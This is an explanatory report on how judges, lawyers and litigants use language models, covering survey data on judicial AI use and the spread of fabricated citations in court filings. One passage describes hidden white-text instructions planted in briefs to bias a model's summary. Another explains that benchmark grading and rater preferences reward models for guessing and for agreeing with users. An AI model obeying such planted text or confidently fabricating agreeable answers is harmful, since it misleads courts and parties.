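# Language Models in the Courts: How Judges, Lawyers and Litigants Use Them, and What Happens to Adjudication

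## How does a court reach a decision, and where do language models come in?

In adjudication, a judge or jury finds the facts of a legal dispute, the court applies the law to them, and the judge gives reasons for a result that binds the parties. Language models are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and answer questions by predicting likely words. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Copilot run on them, as do the newer research tools in legal databases. Judges, their staff, lawyers and people without lawyers now use these systems to research, draft and argue. Their effect depends a good deal on when in a case they are used, and one ordinary lawsuit shows the stages.

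### From complaint to judgment

In 1975 Bessemer City, North Carolina, needed a new recreation director. Eight people applied, and the only woman among them was Phyllis Anderson, a 39-year-old schoolteacher. A committee of four men and one woman interviewed them and chose Donald Kincaid, a 24-year-old with a new degree in physical education. The four men voted for him, and the woman, Auddie Boone, voted for Anderson. The dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court, whose 1985 opinion in *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City, North Carolina* recounts these events.

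Anderson went first to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for job discrimination. The agency took five years to find reasonable cause for her charge, failed to broker a settlement, and sent her the letter that allowed her to sue. According to *Civil Cases*, the U.S. Courts' public guide, a federal lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff describes the harm, explains how the defendant caused it, shows that the court has power over the matter, and asks for a remedy. The defendant can ask the judge to dismiss the case early, for example because the complaint fails to state a claim the law will enforce, as U.S. Courts explains elsewhere. If the case continues, the sides must give each other documents and the names of witnesses, a stage called discovery. Either side may then seek summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The judge first checks whether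 the parties still dispute any fact that matters, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas explains to litigants. Many cases settle along the way. Those that remain go to trial before a jury or a judge alone, and the plaintiff has to show that her account is more likely true than not.

Throughout the case, the lawyers file briefs, which are written arguments based on statutes and precedents. Anderson's statute was Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars employers from refusing to hire someone because of sex. A precedent is an earlier ruling on the same legal point. Lower courts must follow the precedents of the courts above them, and judges elsewhere may find them persuasive. A 1982 Supreme Court precedent shaped Anderson's appeal by holding that whether an employer discriminated on purpose is a question of fact. Anyone can look up a ruling from its reference. For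 example, "470 U.S. 564" means volume 470 of the Supreme Court's official reports, page 564, where Anderson's case begins. A precedent has weight because the other side and the judge can read it for themselves.

Anderson's trial took two days. The judge, sitting without a jury, heard her, Kincaid and all five committee members. He found that she was the better qualified candidate for a job that covered much more than sport, and that the men on the committee were biased. One had testified that a woman would find the job "real hard", and another had encouraged only men to apply. Only Anderson had faced serious questions about her spouse's view of the job. Boone recalled making a remark to Kincaid about his new bride, but the judge took it as a sarcastic aside. He did not believe two committeemen who remembered the interviews differently. He awarded Anderson $30,397 in back pay, plus her lawyer's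 fees.

Judges seldom produce such rulings alone. A judge's office, called chambers, includes law clerks and interns. The clerks research the law, write memoranda on the parties' arguments, and draft orders and findings. In this case, though, the winning side wrote the first full draft. The judge issued a short memorandum announcing the result and the main reasons, and asked Anderson's lawyer to write detailed findings. The city objected at length, the lawyer replied, and the judge then issued his own version.

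The appeal court thought this procedure called for closer scrutiny. The Supreme Court agreed that a lawyer who already knows the judge's decision may exaggerate, and it had criticised judges for copying such drafts. It nevertheless held that even findings a judge adopts word for word are the court's own, so who wrote the text did not settle whether the judge had made the decision. Here it saw no reason to doubt that the findings were "the judge's own considered conclusions", because the judge had set the framework before anyone drafted, the city had used its chance to answer, and the final text differed considerably from the lawyer's.

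Judges have a duty to write out their decisions. In Minnesota, the Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 52. Findings by the Court* requires a judge who sits without a jury to "find the facts specially" and to state the legal conclusions separately. The losing party can learn from the reasons why she lost, and later courts can follow the ruling. An appeal court can also check the reasons. In Anderson's case, the city could attack three specific findings because the judge had set them out one by one.

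### What an appeal court may re-examine

Appellate judges work from the trial record instead of holding a second trial, and the standard of review determines how closely they may examine each part of the ruling.

Appeal courts decide questions of law "de novo", meaning without deference to the judge below. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *U. S. Bank N. A. v. Village at Lakeridge, LLC* (2018), a bankrupt company needed the consent of a creditor who was not an "insider". The Bankruptcy Code names directors, officers and people in control as insiders, but its list is open-ended, so courts have devised tests for everyone else. Which test applies is a purely legal question, according to the law firm Patterson Belknap's summary of the case, so an appeal court decides it de novo.

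Appeal courts review findings of fact for "clear error", which means they may overturn one only if the whole record leaves them with a "definite and firm conviction that a mistake has been committed." In Anderson's case the appeal judges read the recreation job as mainly athletic and concluded that Kincaid was the better candidate. The Supreme Court found both readings plausible and reversed, because when the evidence permits two views, the trial judge's choice between them cannot be clear error. The same deference applies to findings based only on documents, even though appeal judges can read those documents just as well. The Court reasoned partly that trial judges gain expertise in finding facts, and that repeating their work on appeal would take a lot of court time and add little accuracy. Deference is greater when a finding depends on which witness to believe, since only the trial judge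 saw and heard the witnesses.

Some questions mix law and fact. In *Lakeridge*, a retired surgeon had paid $5,000 for a $2.76 million claim against a bankrupt company. A company officer, with whom he allegedly had a romance, had offered it to him. The question was whether the two had dealt with each other as strangers would. The Court held that the standard of review depends on whether answering such a question is mainly legal or mainly factual work. This was factual work, so the bankruptcy judge's answer stood.

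When a new source of mistakes enters the courts, appeals are therefore more likely to correct errors of law than errors of fact. If a trial judge misreads a precedent and the loser appeals, three more judges will consider the point afresh. But a finding based on a slanted summary of the testimony will probably survive so long as the record makes it plausible.

### How a language model writes, and why it can invent a case

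Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, adjusting it until it gives high probability to the words that actually come next. They then turn it into an assistant that answers questions, a stage called post-training. When a lawyer types a query, the model computes a probability for each possible next word or fragment, adds one to the text, and repeats. It doesn't look anything up unless someone has connected it to a search tool. The UK Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), written for judges in England and Wales, concludes that a chatbot's answer is the most likely combination of words, which is not necessarily the most accurate one.

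Falsehoods would follow from this training even if every document in it were true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved it by way of a simpler task. Mix true statements with an equal number of plausible false ones, and sort them into valid and invalid. Any language model can serve as the sorter: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. The researchers showed that, apart from small correction terms,

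error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting.

When facts follow a pattern, as spelling does, sorting is easy and the bound is close to zero. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so if it never appeared in training, the sorter can do no better than a coin toss. The bound is twice the sorter's error rate, which in this case makes it 100 percent. Kalai and colleagues also linked errors to rarity, arguing that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

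A legal citation combines both kinds of fact. Its form (two parties, a volume, an abbreviation, a page, a year) recurs in countless rulings, and a model reproduces it faultlessly. The numbers that belong to a particular case are as arbitrary as a birthday. Courts cite Anderson's case so often that a model will very likely get "470 U.S. 564" right, but for an obscure trial court order the same process can produce a perfectly formed citation that refers to nothing. A fabricated citation, which many people call a hallucination, is a reference to a nonexistent case, quotation or statute that a model has produced and someone presents as real. It looks convincing because readers notice the form first, and the model has learned the form best.

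Post-training could teach models to output "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten prominent benchmarks and found that nine marked answers simply right or wrong and gave nothing for abstaining, so a model that always answers outscores one that abstains when unsure. They proposed stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1−*t*) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90 per cent, a model would lose nine points for a mistake and would gain by answering only if its confidence were above 90 per cent. Human ratings used in post-training add to the problem, because raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them, according to the research review in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). This is a problem for lawyers, who usually hope to find a case that supports their side.

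Researchers disagree about whether fabrication can be eliminated. The same review cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid it on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues answer that a system could easily avoid it by answering a fixed set of questions from a database and responding "I don't know" to all others. Few lawyers would pay for a system that limited, which is roughly why the dispute matters less in practice than it might seem.

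Vendors offer retrieval as a remedy. The software first searches a collection of real documents, and the model then bases its answer on what the search finds. The citation can come from an actual record instead of from patterns the model has learned, and the reader can open the document and compare. But the model still composes its sentences about the case in the same way as before, so it can attach a real citation to a proposition the case does not support. The search can also return the wrong case, or none. Kalai and colleagues point out that grading answers as right or wrong still rewards guessing when the search doesn't find the answer. In tests, researchers have found that tools built for legal research still make errors.

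### The same case with language models in it

If Anderson sued today without a lawyer, she would be a self-represented litigant ("pro se" in American courts, a "litigant in person" in English ones), and a chatbot might well write her complaint. It could turn her account of the interview into a claim under the right statute, which a complaint needs to survive an early motion to dismiss. It could also cite a precedent that does not exist. The UK Judiciary's guidance says that chatbots may be the only help some litigants get, and that these litigants rarely have the skills to check the answers.

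If both sides had lawyers, a language model would more likely affect the case through the briefs. The traditional safeguards there are strong in theory, because each lawyer is responsible for what he files and the opponent has every reason to look up the cases he cites. A newer hazard is hidden text, set in white type on a white page, that gives instructions to any model processing the document. If a clerk asked a chatbot to summarise the city's brief, these instructions could bias the summary.

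The clerk's research memo is harder to check because neither party sees it. A clerk might use a model to condense the testimony of seven witnesses or to find precedents on job interviews, and the result would then partly shape how the judge reads the case. The danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it, even when it is wrong. The risk is greatest when the subject is unfamiliar. Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, writes in Law360's *Judges On AI* that she treats a task as high-risk when she knows little about the subject, because then "the model could easily lead me astray." She prefers to upload the text of a rule rather than trust the model to recall it. Still, delegating is tempting. In *Judging AI* (2025), a federal judge who had presided over a voting-rights trial with thousands of pages of evidence described how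 such tools might reduce the work.

The judge then drafts the ruling. A model could expand a short memorandum into full findings, much as Anderson's lawyer did, and the judge could still set the framework first and rewrite the draft afterwards. But the city would lose its chance to object to the draft before it became a ruling. The city might not even learn that a model was used, since the UK Judiciary tells judges that they generally need not describe their preparatory work, though it also tells them always to read the underlying documents themselves.

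Many judges begin with a statute's ordinary meaning, which is what its words mean to a normal speaker. To find that meaning, some now consult a chatbot as well as a dictionary. Nobody in Anderson's case disputed the meaning of a word in Title VII, but "insider" in *Lakeridge* is the kind of term a judge might look up this way. Because the meaning of a statute is a question of law, an appeal court would consider it afresh.

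On appeal, the lawyers write new briefs and different clerks prepare new memoranda, so language models can be used at all the same points again, and similar tools at both levels might make the same mistakes. Anderson's appeal also shows how little room the higher court has to correct findings of fact.

This raises two questions that evidence can help answer. The first is whether the judge still decides the case. In Anderson's case, the Supreme Court could answer this from the record, because the judge had announced his reasons before the lawyer wrote a draft. When a judge uses a language model, there may be no such record, and it matters whether the judge formed a view before or after reading the model's output. The second is whether errors are still caught by the lawyer before filing, the opponent, the clerk or judge who opens the cited case, or an appeal court, which reviews legal questions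 afresh but is largely bound by the trial court's findings of fact.

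## How many judges use language models, and for what?

The most careful count so far comes from the American federal courts. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) listed 1,738 active bankruptcy judges, magistrate judges (who handle much of the work before trial), district judges (who preside over trials) and appeal judges. They picked about 29 percent of each group at random, 502 judges in all. Random selection matters because a survey of volunteers, such as the audience at a legal technology conference, would mostly count enthusiasts. They emailed the judges a short questionnaire in December 2025, and only 112 replied. One of the five authors, Xavier Rodriguez, is a federal judge who has embraced AI, but only the researchers at Northwestern University could see how each judge answered.

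### What federal judges reported

The researchers listed twelve AI products, including ChatGPT and the research tools in the legal database Westlaw, and asked how often judges used each one in their work. About 62 percent of respondents had used at least one, but only 22.4 percent did so weekly or daily. Another 19.6 percent used one monthly, and 19.6 percent rarely. Westlaw's AI research tool was the most widely used, at 38.4 percent, compared with 28.6 percent for ChatGPT. Judges seem to prefer products that search a collection of real cases. One judge who works without staff wanted the AI features in Westlaw or its rival Lexis "because I can trust them to find real cases", but did not yet have permission to use them.

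The researchers then asked judges which tasks they used AI for, and 110 answered. Of these, 51 percent ticked "I don't use AI in my work". The others could tick more than one task.

| Task | Share of judges | Number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% | 33 |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% | 17 |
| Drafting documents not filed in cases, such as letters | 7.3% | 8 |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% | 5 |
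| Editing documents filed in cases | 2.7% | 3 |
| Drafting documents filed in cases, such as orders | 1.8% | 2 |
| Making decisions | 1.8% | 2 |

Two judges said they used AI to make decisions, and their published comments do not explain what they meant. Jaitley and colleagues also sorted the tasks into broader categories and put 10.9 percent of judges under "decision making". That category includes judges who used AI to prepare questions for a hearing, so it is a poor measure of how many let a model influence the outcome.

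The number of judges who use models for research probably matters more for adjudication than the number who use them for drafting. A judge who never drafts with a model may still choose which precedents to read from a list a model produced, and the order will not show it.

Some 39.8 percent of judges said that others in their chambers used AI for legal research, about ten points more than said they did so themselves. A third of judges allow AI in chambers (25.9 percent permit it and 7.4 percent also encourage it), 17.6 percent discourage it, 20.4 percent formally prohibit it and 24.1 percent have no official policy. Bankruptcy judges are the most permissive, with 6.7 percent prohibiting it, compared with about 26 percent of magistrate and district judges. But chambers with opposite policies may work in much the same way. One judge who encourages AI has a firm policy against letting it generate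 any part of an order, while another who formally prohibits it lets clerks do legal research with Westlaw's version.

### How far to trust the figures

The researchers' margin of error, plus or minus nine percentage points, covers only random sampling error and assumes that the 390 judges who never replied resemble the 112 who did. If none of the 390 had ever used AI, the true share of users among the sampled judges would be 14 percent (69 of 502). If all of them had, it would be 91 percent. Both extremes are very unlikely, but the range shows how much the estimate depends on the assumption. Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026) reported that more than half of U.S. federal judges are at least experimenting with AI. That may well be true, but the survey supports it only if judges who use AI were about as likely to reply as those who don't. Judges who are curious about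 AI may have been more likely to reply, and judges who use it quietly may have been less likely.

Response rates also varied by court. A third of the bankruptcy judges answered, but only six of the 51 appeal judges did, so the survey provides almost no evidence about appeal courts. Estimates of rare uses are also uncertain because the sample is small. It could easily include two judges who make decisions with AI if the real share were anywhere from about 0.2 to 6 percent.

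Fifteen judges who ticked "I don't use AI in my work" had also reported using one of the listed products, three of them weekly. The researchers chose not to define AI, and one judge asked whether text prediction would count. The share of respondents who use AI is 62 percent by the product question and 49 percent by the other.

Embarrassment could also have led some judges to underreport their use, even though the researchers promised confidentiality. Two months before the survey, a federal judge in New Jersey blamed a flawed opinion on an intern's use of generative AI and banned the technology in his chambers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). One respondent said they would seriously consider resigning if they published an opinion with invented citations.

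The figures for staff are the least reliable, because they record what judges believe about other people. One judge wrote, "I am not certain whether they use any type of AI". Another avoids AI but receives research from a spouse who uses it. A third learned that a clerk had tried AI only because she mentioned it. After finishing a memo, the clerk had asked an AI tool for one on the same question, and ten of the eleven cases it cited were fake. Jaitley and colleagues think that judges are more likely to miss staff use than to imagine it, which seems right. The 45 percent who said that nobody else in chambers uses AI are therefore best understood as judges who don't know of any such use.

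Most American judges sit in state courts, which the survey left out. Thomson Reuters (2025), which owns Westlaw, surveyed judges and staff in state, county and municipal courts, and 17 percent said their court was using generative AI. This figure can't be compared with the federal one because respondents were describing their court as an institution, and a judge can use ChatGPT even if the court hasn't adopted any AI tools.

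### What early adopters do with it

Interviews give a better picture of how judges work with these tools. The National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI* summarises thirteen one-hour conversations that the Center and the Thomson Reuters Institute held with state and federal judges in ten states in October and November 2025. All thirteen use generative AI, but the organisers chose people they knew to be early adopters, so we can't infer from this how common its use is among judges in general. All of them insisted that judges must remain "the deciders".

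Much of the use the judges described is outside any case, such as planning training events, finding ideas for speeches and turning recorded meetings into notes. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that some have also tried models for summarising filings, thinking up questions for oral argument and drafting opinions, though they drafted opinions this way only after deciding the case independently. Several compared the model to a judicial intern and gave it only questions whose general answer they already knew.

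Several of the thirteen interviewees don't use language models for legal research, because checking the output took as much time as they had saved. But research was by far the most common use in the Northwestern survey. The difference may be partly because Westlaw's tool makes checking quicker, since the judge can open the cited case in the same database. Some judges may also check less thoroughly than the interviewees did.

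The Center and the Institute later discussed these practices in a webinar, which Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Beyond the Anecdotes* (2026) describes. Some judges ask for a short primer on technical vocabulary before hearing an expert witness, so they can ask better questions. Others upload procedural rules and local regulations, then instruct the model to answer only from those texts, cite them and state when it is unsure. The account treats invented cases as an easier problem than slant, which is harder to notice, because citation-checking software can detect them. If a judge asks for a framework in employment discrimination law, the model may organise it in a way that favours the employer, because lawyers who defend employers publish more commentary online. A judge with a case like Phyllis Anderson's could adopt a framework that favours her opponent without realising it.

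The interviewees answer the worry that a model might take over the decision by saying that they decide first and draft afterwards. Unlike the memorandum in Anderson's case, a private decision usually leaves no proof that it came before the draft. Some uses also come before the decision. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reported that Anthony Porcelli, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that had just come up.

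### Tools that courts supply

One federal judge in the Northwestern survey complained that "the approved AI tools in the judiciary are basically nil". Other court systems have built or bought tools for their judges, some of which contribute much more directly to the ruling than others.

Judges in England and Wales have Microsoft Copilot on their internal platform, eJudiciary, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026). In a lecture that a British newsletter covered as *Judging AI*, Sir Colin Birss, the senior judge of the High Court's chancery division, described how they use it. After finishing a judgment, he asks Copilot to find internal inconsistencies, then accepts or rejects each suggestion. Colleagues use AI to propose redactions in judgments that must not identify someone, and it has caught details that would identify a person only in combination. Others use it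 for transcripts and for searching old emails. A part-time judge told the newsletter that the secure version is not very adept and finds legal sources less easily than the big commercial models.

Nearly all of this happens after the judge has written something, and only the judge reviews the output. Birss knows of no judge who has AI write whole judgments, according to Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says*. Some judges use AI earlier. A tribunal judge named McNall, for example, used it to summarise the documents before he reached his decision, and chose to disclose this in the ruling, according to Legal Futures' *Judge says he used AI to summarise documents for ruling*.

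New Jersey's state courts run a commercially available language model inside the judiciary's own network, so that only authenticated users can reach it and the documents they upload stay there. Users ask it questions about those documents. The system began with eleven people in early 2025 and now has more than 2,000 users, according to Law360's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption*, though that figure does not separate judges from staff or daily users from people who logged in once. The courts in Cook County, Illinois, have not cleared any tool for judges. Judge Nichole Patton said "We have no clue" when asked which of her colleagues use AI.

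The National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees Brazil's courts, counted 157 AI projects in 43 courts for its *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025). The courts were regularly using 92 of them and had started 128 since the beginning of 2024. Some only sort or label cases, but 69 involve summarising documents and 56 involve generating text such as draft orders and judgments. A national rule allows such drafting if a judge checks and revises each draft and takes full responsibility for it, according to the newspaper Tribuna de Minas.

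The quality of the drafts is harder to determine. Only 13 of the 157 projects have public performance reports, and 48 have no formal performance measures. A judge revising a draft therefore has little evidence about where the tool tends to go wrong.

The courts of Shenzhen, a city of 17 million in southern China, have gone furthest in using a language model to produce rulings. Their system covers case filing, document review, hearings and drafting, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2024) describes how judges there produce an opinion. The judge makes an initial decision, the model writes reasoning to support it, and the judge revises that reasoning into the final judgment.

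The American interviewees recommend the same order, and Liu and Li expect it to last because judges remain answerable for the outcome however good the models become. They also warn that a model may entrench a mistake if it writes reasons for whatever result it is given, because it gives the judge a fluent argument for a view the judge already holds. Their experiment with real judges gave mixed evidence on this, but the worry is plausible, since a judge who has to write out the reasons may discover that they do not hold together.

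### Routine and occasional use

Sir Geoffrey Vos, head of civil justice in England and Wales, believes that judges in China, Brazil and Argentina already make decisions with extensive help from AI. He said so in an Edinburgh lecture, *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (2026), but gave no figures, and few exist.

In the American sample, six of the 112 judges used an AI tool every day. Four were magistrate judges, and all six used Westlaw's research tool daily. No judge used ChatGPT every day. Thirty-two percent of bankruptcy judges used some tool at least weekly, compared with 14 percent of district judges. The minority of federal judges who use AI regularly therefore seem to use it mostly as a new way to search a database they already relied on.

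Brazil has a larger but older survey. Maranhão (2024), in *O uso da Inteligência Artificial Generativa no Poder Judiciário Brasileiro*, reports on a questionnaire that the CNJ sent to all 18,464 of the country's judges in May 2024. About 9 percent answered. Of these, 49.4 percent had tried a generative AI tool for text, private use included, but only about a sixth had used one at work. Among the judges who had tried one, 78 percent used it rarely or occasionally, and only five relied mainly on a version supplied by their court. Use was largely private experimentation with free software, and most users, judges and staff alike, did not tell colleagues or superiors. The courts have since built most of the 157 projects. By late 2025, 33 of the 51 courts that answered a second CNJ questionnaire had AI in operation, according to the CNJ's *Relatório de IA no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025). Both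 inventories count courts and projects, not how many judgments are first drafted by AI.

The strongest sign of routine use comes from Shenzhen. *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026) reports an announcement by the city's intermediate court that each judge in the city handled an average of 744 cases in 2025, about three every working day and 249 more than the year before. The court's AI system now covers 85 procedures, and dozens more Chinese cities are to adopt it. The figures are the court's own, and it credits the system for the increase without showing that the mix of cases stayed the same. The Chinese Academy of Engineering says the time needed to prepare a document has fallen from an hour to under five minutes, but neither source records how long judges spend revising what the model wrote.

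## Why do fabricated citations keep reaching courts?

In June 2023 P. Kevin Castel, a federal judge in New York, fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, the case that made fabricated citations famous. Their client was suing the airline over an injury, and the airline had asked the judge to dismiss the case. The lawyers' research subscription gave them limited access to federal precedents, so they used ChatGPT, and their brief cited at least six decisions that do not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, Mata's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the judge punished them for standing by the cases as well as for the original error, and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

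One of those opinions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, briefly entered the legal databases. Castel had attached a copy to his ruling, watermarked with a warning not to cite it. Westlaw and Lexis both loaded its full text and linked the citations inside it, which led to other fake cases. The publishers replaced the text with an image within a few days, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). By June 2026 only one other court had cited *Varghese*, in a ruling that disciplined a lawyer for the same mistake. The publishers' correction did not stop lawyers and litigants from filing invented cases.

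### What the best-known count measures

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, began collecting rulings on such filings in April 2025, when he realised there was little data about them. He had 116 rulings from 12 countries a month later (Willison, 2025) and 712 by late December (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*). The count was 1,545 in early June 2026 (*Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026), 2,184 on 10 October, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, and 2,334 on 23 November (Robert, 2026).

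Charlotin's list covers decisions in which a court or tribunal discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. It also includes some decisions in which AI use remained an allegation. An entry therefore doesn't always mean that a party was punished, or even that AI caused the error. In a Missouri insurance case on the list, the court eventually accepted an audit suggesting that a person had caused the mistakes.

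The count is not an error rate either, because researchers don't know how many fabrications went unnoticed or how many filings people wrote with AI. Clio, which sells software to law firms, offers a rough substitute in *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*. It compares about 955 documented American cases with the roughly 40 million lawsuits filed in the country since January 2023, or one for every 41,000. This ratio understates the problem, because many lawsuits end in default or settlement before anyone writes a legal argument and, as Clio itself warns, some bad citations go undetected. Still, it helps to explain why Charlotin, who has read more of these rulings than almost anyone, told Robert that he does not think there are "that many cases, all things considered."

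Robert also reported a decline. Charlotin's database has 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the first eight weeks of the fourth. Part of this decline will probably disappear, because Charlotin finds some decisions late. The four figures add up to 1,390, but the database grew by about 1,620 over the same period, so more than 200 of the additions must have been older decisions. He will presumably find more from the summer and autumn too.

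### Invented cases, false quotations and false facts

Most of the rulings concern invented cases. Of the fifty entries in Charlotin's list dated 4 to 18 November 2025, 39 include at least one. An invented case is the easiest error to catch, because anyone who looks up the citation will find nothing or a different case. Free Law Project, an American non-profit, offers a free lookup page and a service for developers that checks a whole brief against more than 18 million citations (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Some filings also cite invented statutes. A lawyer in British Columbia based fraud claims on a provincial "Fraudulent Transactions Act" that does not exist.

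A false quotation from a real case is harder to notice than an invented case, because the citation leads to a genuine opinion, often on the right subject. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Elrod (2026) wrote for the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, that the problem now often takes this form. Her court had found 16 fabricated quotations in one reply brief. A judge could easily have written many of them, such as "Sanctions must not be used as mere fee-shifting devices."

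People also cite real cases for things the courts never decided. The lawyer in *Fletcher* wrote that an earlier Fifth Circuit ruling had reversed a penalty against a lawyer, when the court had upheld it. A citation checker will miss this error because the name, volume and page are all correct, so someone has to read the opinion. A later court may also have overturned the cited case. Lawyers catch that with a citator, a commercial service that tracks how later courts have treated each ruling.

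Some filings misstate the facts of the dispute itself. The *Fletcher* brief wrongly said that the opposing lender's lawyers had made a concession, and put part of it in quotation marks. The lawyer also wrote that the lender had never served a formal motion for sanctions, though it had. According to Charlotin, a court in Darmstadt, Germany, reduced an expert's fee to zero because of fabricated material.

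False facts may be the most serious of these errors, even though the list contains few of them. Anyone can check a precedent in a public database, but the evidence in a case is in that case's record, which only the parties and the judge know well. Appeal courts also defer to a trial judge's findings of fact, so invented testimony in those findings could be harder to correct than an invented precedent.

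### Who gets caught, and how the errors get in

Vaquill counted 1,492 American entries in October 2026. Self-represented litigants account for 885 of them. Lawyers appear in 587, although they have the training and the duty to check their citations.

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn looked up the firms behind the filings in 114 American cases from Charlotin's database, covering June 2023 to early October 2025. Of the 129 firms and public offices involved, half were solo practices and another 40 percent had between 2 and 25 lawyers. Only two had more than a thousand. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56 percent of the cases and the defendant in 31 percent. The rest were matters such as bankruptcies and family disputes, where those labels don't fit well.

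These results describe the lawyers courts catch, who may differ from the lawyers who make mistakes. Pfefferkorn notes that small practices dominate the American profession, so they would make up much of any such list, and she did not compare her sample with lawyers in general. Large firms have more people to read a brief before it is filed, which may keep some errors from reaching a court.

Whether fabricated citations are caught also depends on the opponent. Someone who sues a company usually faces a law firm with the time and incentive to look up every case, so errors on the plaintiff's side may be caught more often. A Connecticut lawyer who cited three invented cases in 2025 had an opponent without a lawyer. The judge remarked that this left no adversary able to point out the fakes, and the court had to investigate them itself. Errors like these are the most likely to go unnoticed when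 the court is busy.

Pfefferkorn found that many of the lawyers had not understood that their tools could be wrong. Heavy caseloads, illness and trust in junior staff also contributed, as they did to careless filings before AI. Some lawyers did real research first, and the errors came in later, when a model reworked their material, so checking the citations before that step would not have caught them. Bloomberg Government's *Texas Attorney Sanctioned Over AI-Generated Citations in Filing* reports that a Texas lawyer found genuine cases on Westlaw, then pasted his draft into ChatGPT's legal tool to improve the writing, and the tool altered some citations and added others. In Kentucky, a lawyer gave ChatGPT a list of cases he had already researched and asked it to highlight the favourable arguments. His filing contained three invented cases.

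Lawyers can also use a model without choosing to. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior prosecutor in England had cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer in an internet search. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory", according to *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post that quotes the report. In February 2025 Lee knew of only two or three British incidents and expected better technology to make them rare. His *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) now lists 100 incidents, some only suspected, and puts 18 percent under lawyers.

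### Why legal research tools still get the law wrong

Lawyers who distrust ChatGPT may still trust products built for legal research, and vendors encouraged that trust. Charlotin compared the vendors' past and present marketing and concluded that most of the main companies overclaimed and later backtracked, at least implicitly, according to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026).

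Varun Magesh and colleagues tested such claims in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), which examined Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, alongside OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4. The tools that use retrieval hallucinated between 17 and 33 percent of the time. Those figures are now out of date because the products have changed. Westlaw's owner, for example, launched CoCounsel Legal in August 2025.

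In a newer test, Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, had models write briefs in disputes built from real American case law and federal court records. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client did not need to give up, dropped good arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Harvey tested whole briefs, so its results cannot show whether the older percentages have fallen, but they suggest that a citation checker would miss the remaining mistakes.

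A retrieval tool can get the law wrong in several ways even when every case it cites is real. The search typically picks the passages worded most like the lawyer's question, but a court that upholds a criminal sentence discusses much the same facts in much the same terms as one that overturns it, so similar wording does not show who won. A matching passage may also be the losing side's argument, or a lower court's view that the judges went on to reject. And if no case supports the lawyer's position, the model can still write that one does.

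The Sixth Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Farris* (2026) gives a clear example. John Farris pleaded guilty in Kentucky, and the trial judge applied sentencing guidelines that treat leaders in drug trafficking more severely. On appeal, his court-appointed lawyer had a staff member upload the trial documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI system, to produce a first draft, then spent six hours working on it. The judges became suspicious at once because the brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results".

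Every case in question was real. The lawyer wrote that the court had reversed a leadership finding in *United States v. Washington*, but the court had upheld it. He also quoted *United States v. Anthony* as holding that nobody had shown that the defendant directed or supervised anyone. That defendant had conceded that he did, and the court had ruled for him on a different point, how to count participants. The quotations from both cases were false, as was a third from the official commentary on the guidelines, and all the errors favoured the client. The judges searched for similar language elsewhere and found none.

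Tools made for lawyers also appear regularly in the records. Courts usually do not learn which tool a lawyer used. Of the 117 American lawyer entries that name one, Vaquill counts about 57 that involve ChatGPT or another GPT model and 30 to 40 that involve a product sold to lawyers. These counts do not show which is safer, because nobody knows how many lawyers use each without incident.

### What courts do to the lawyers

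In *Farris* the Sixth Circuit removed the lawyer, refused to pay him for the appeal, and sent its opinion to its chief judge and the Kentucky Bar Association for possible discipline. The court credited his prompt and candid admission and noted that he had no disciplinary record in 40 years. Removing him also delayed Farris's appeal, because a new lawyer had to start the briefs again.

Other courts have chosen very different penalties, often depending on how the lawyer behaved once the error came to light.

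| Case | What the lawyers did | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
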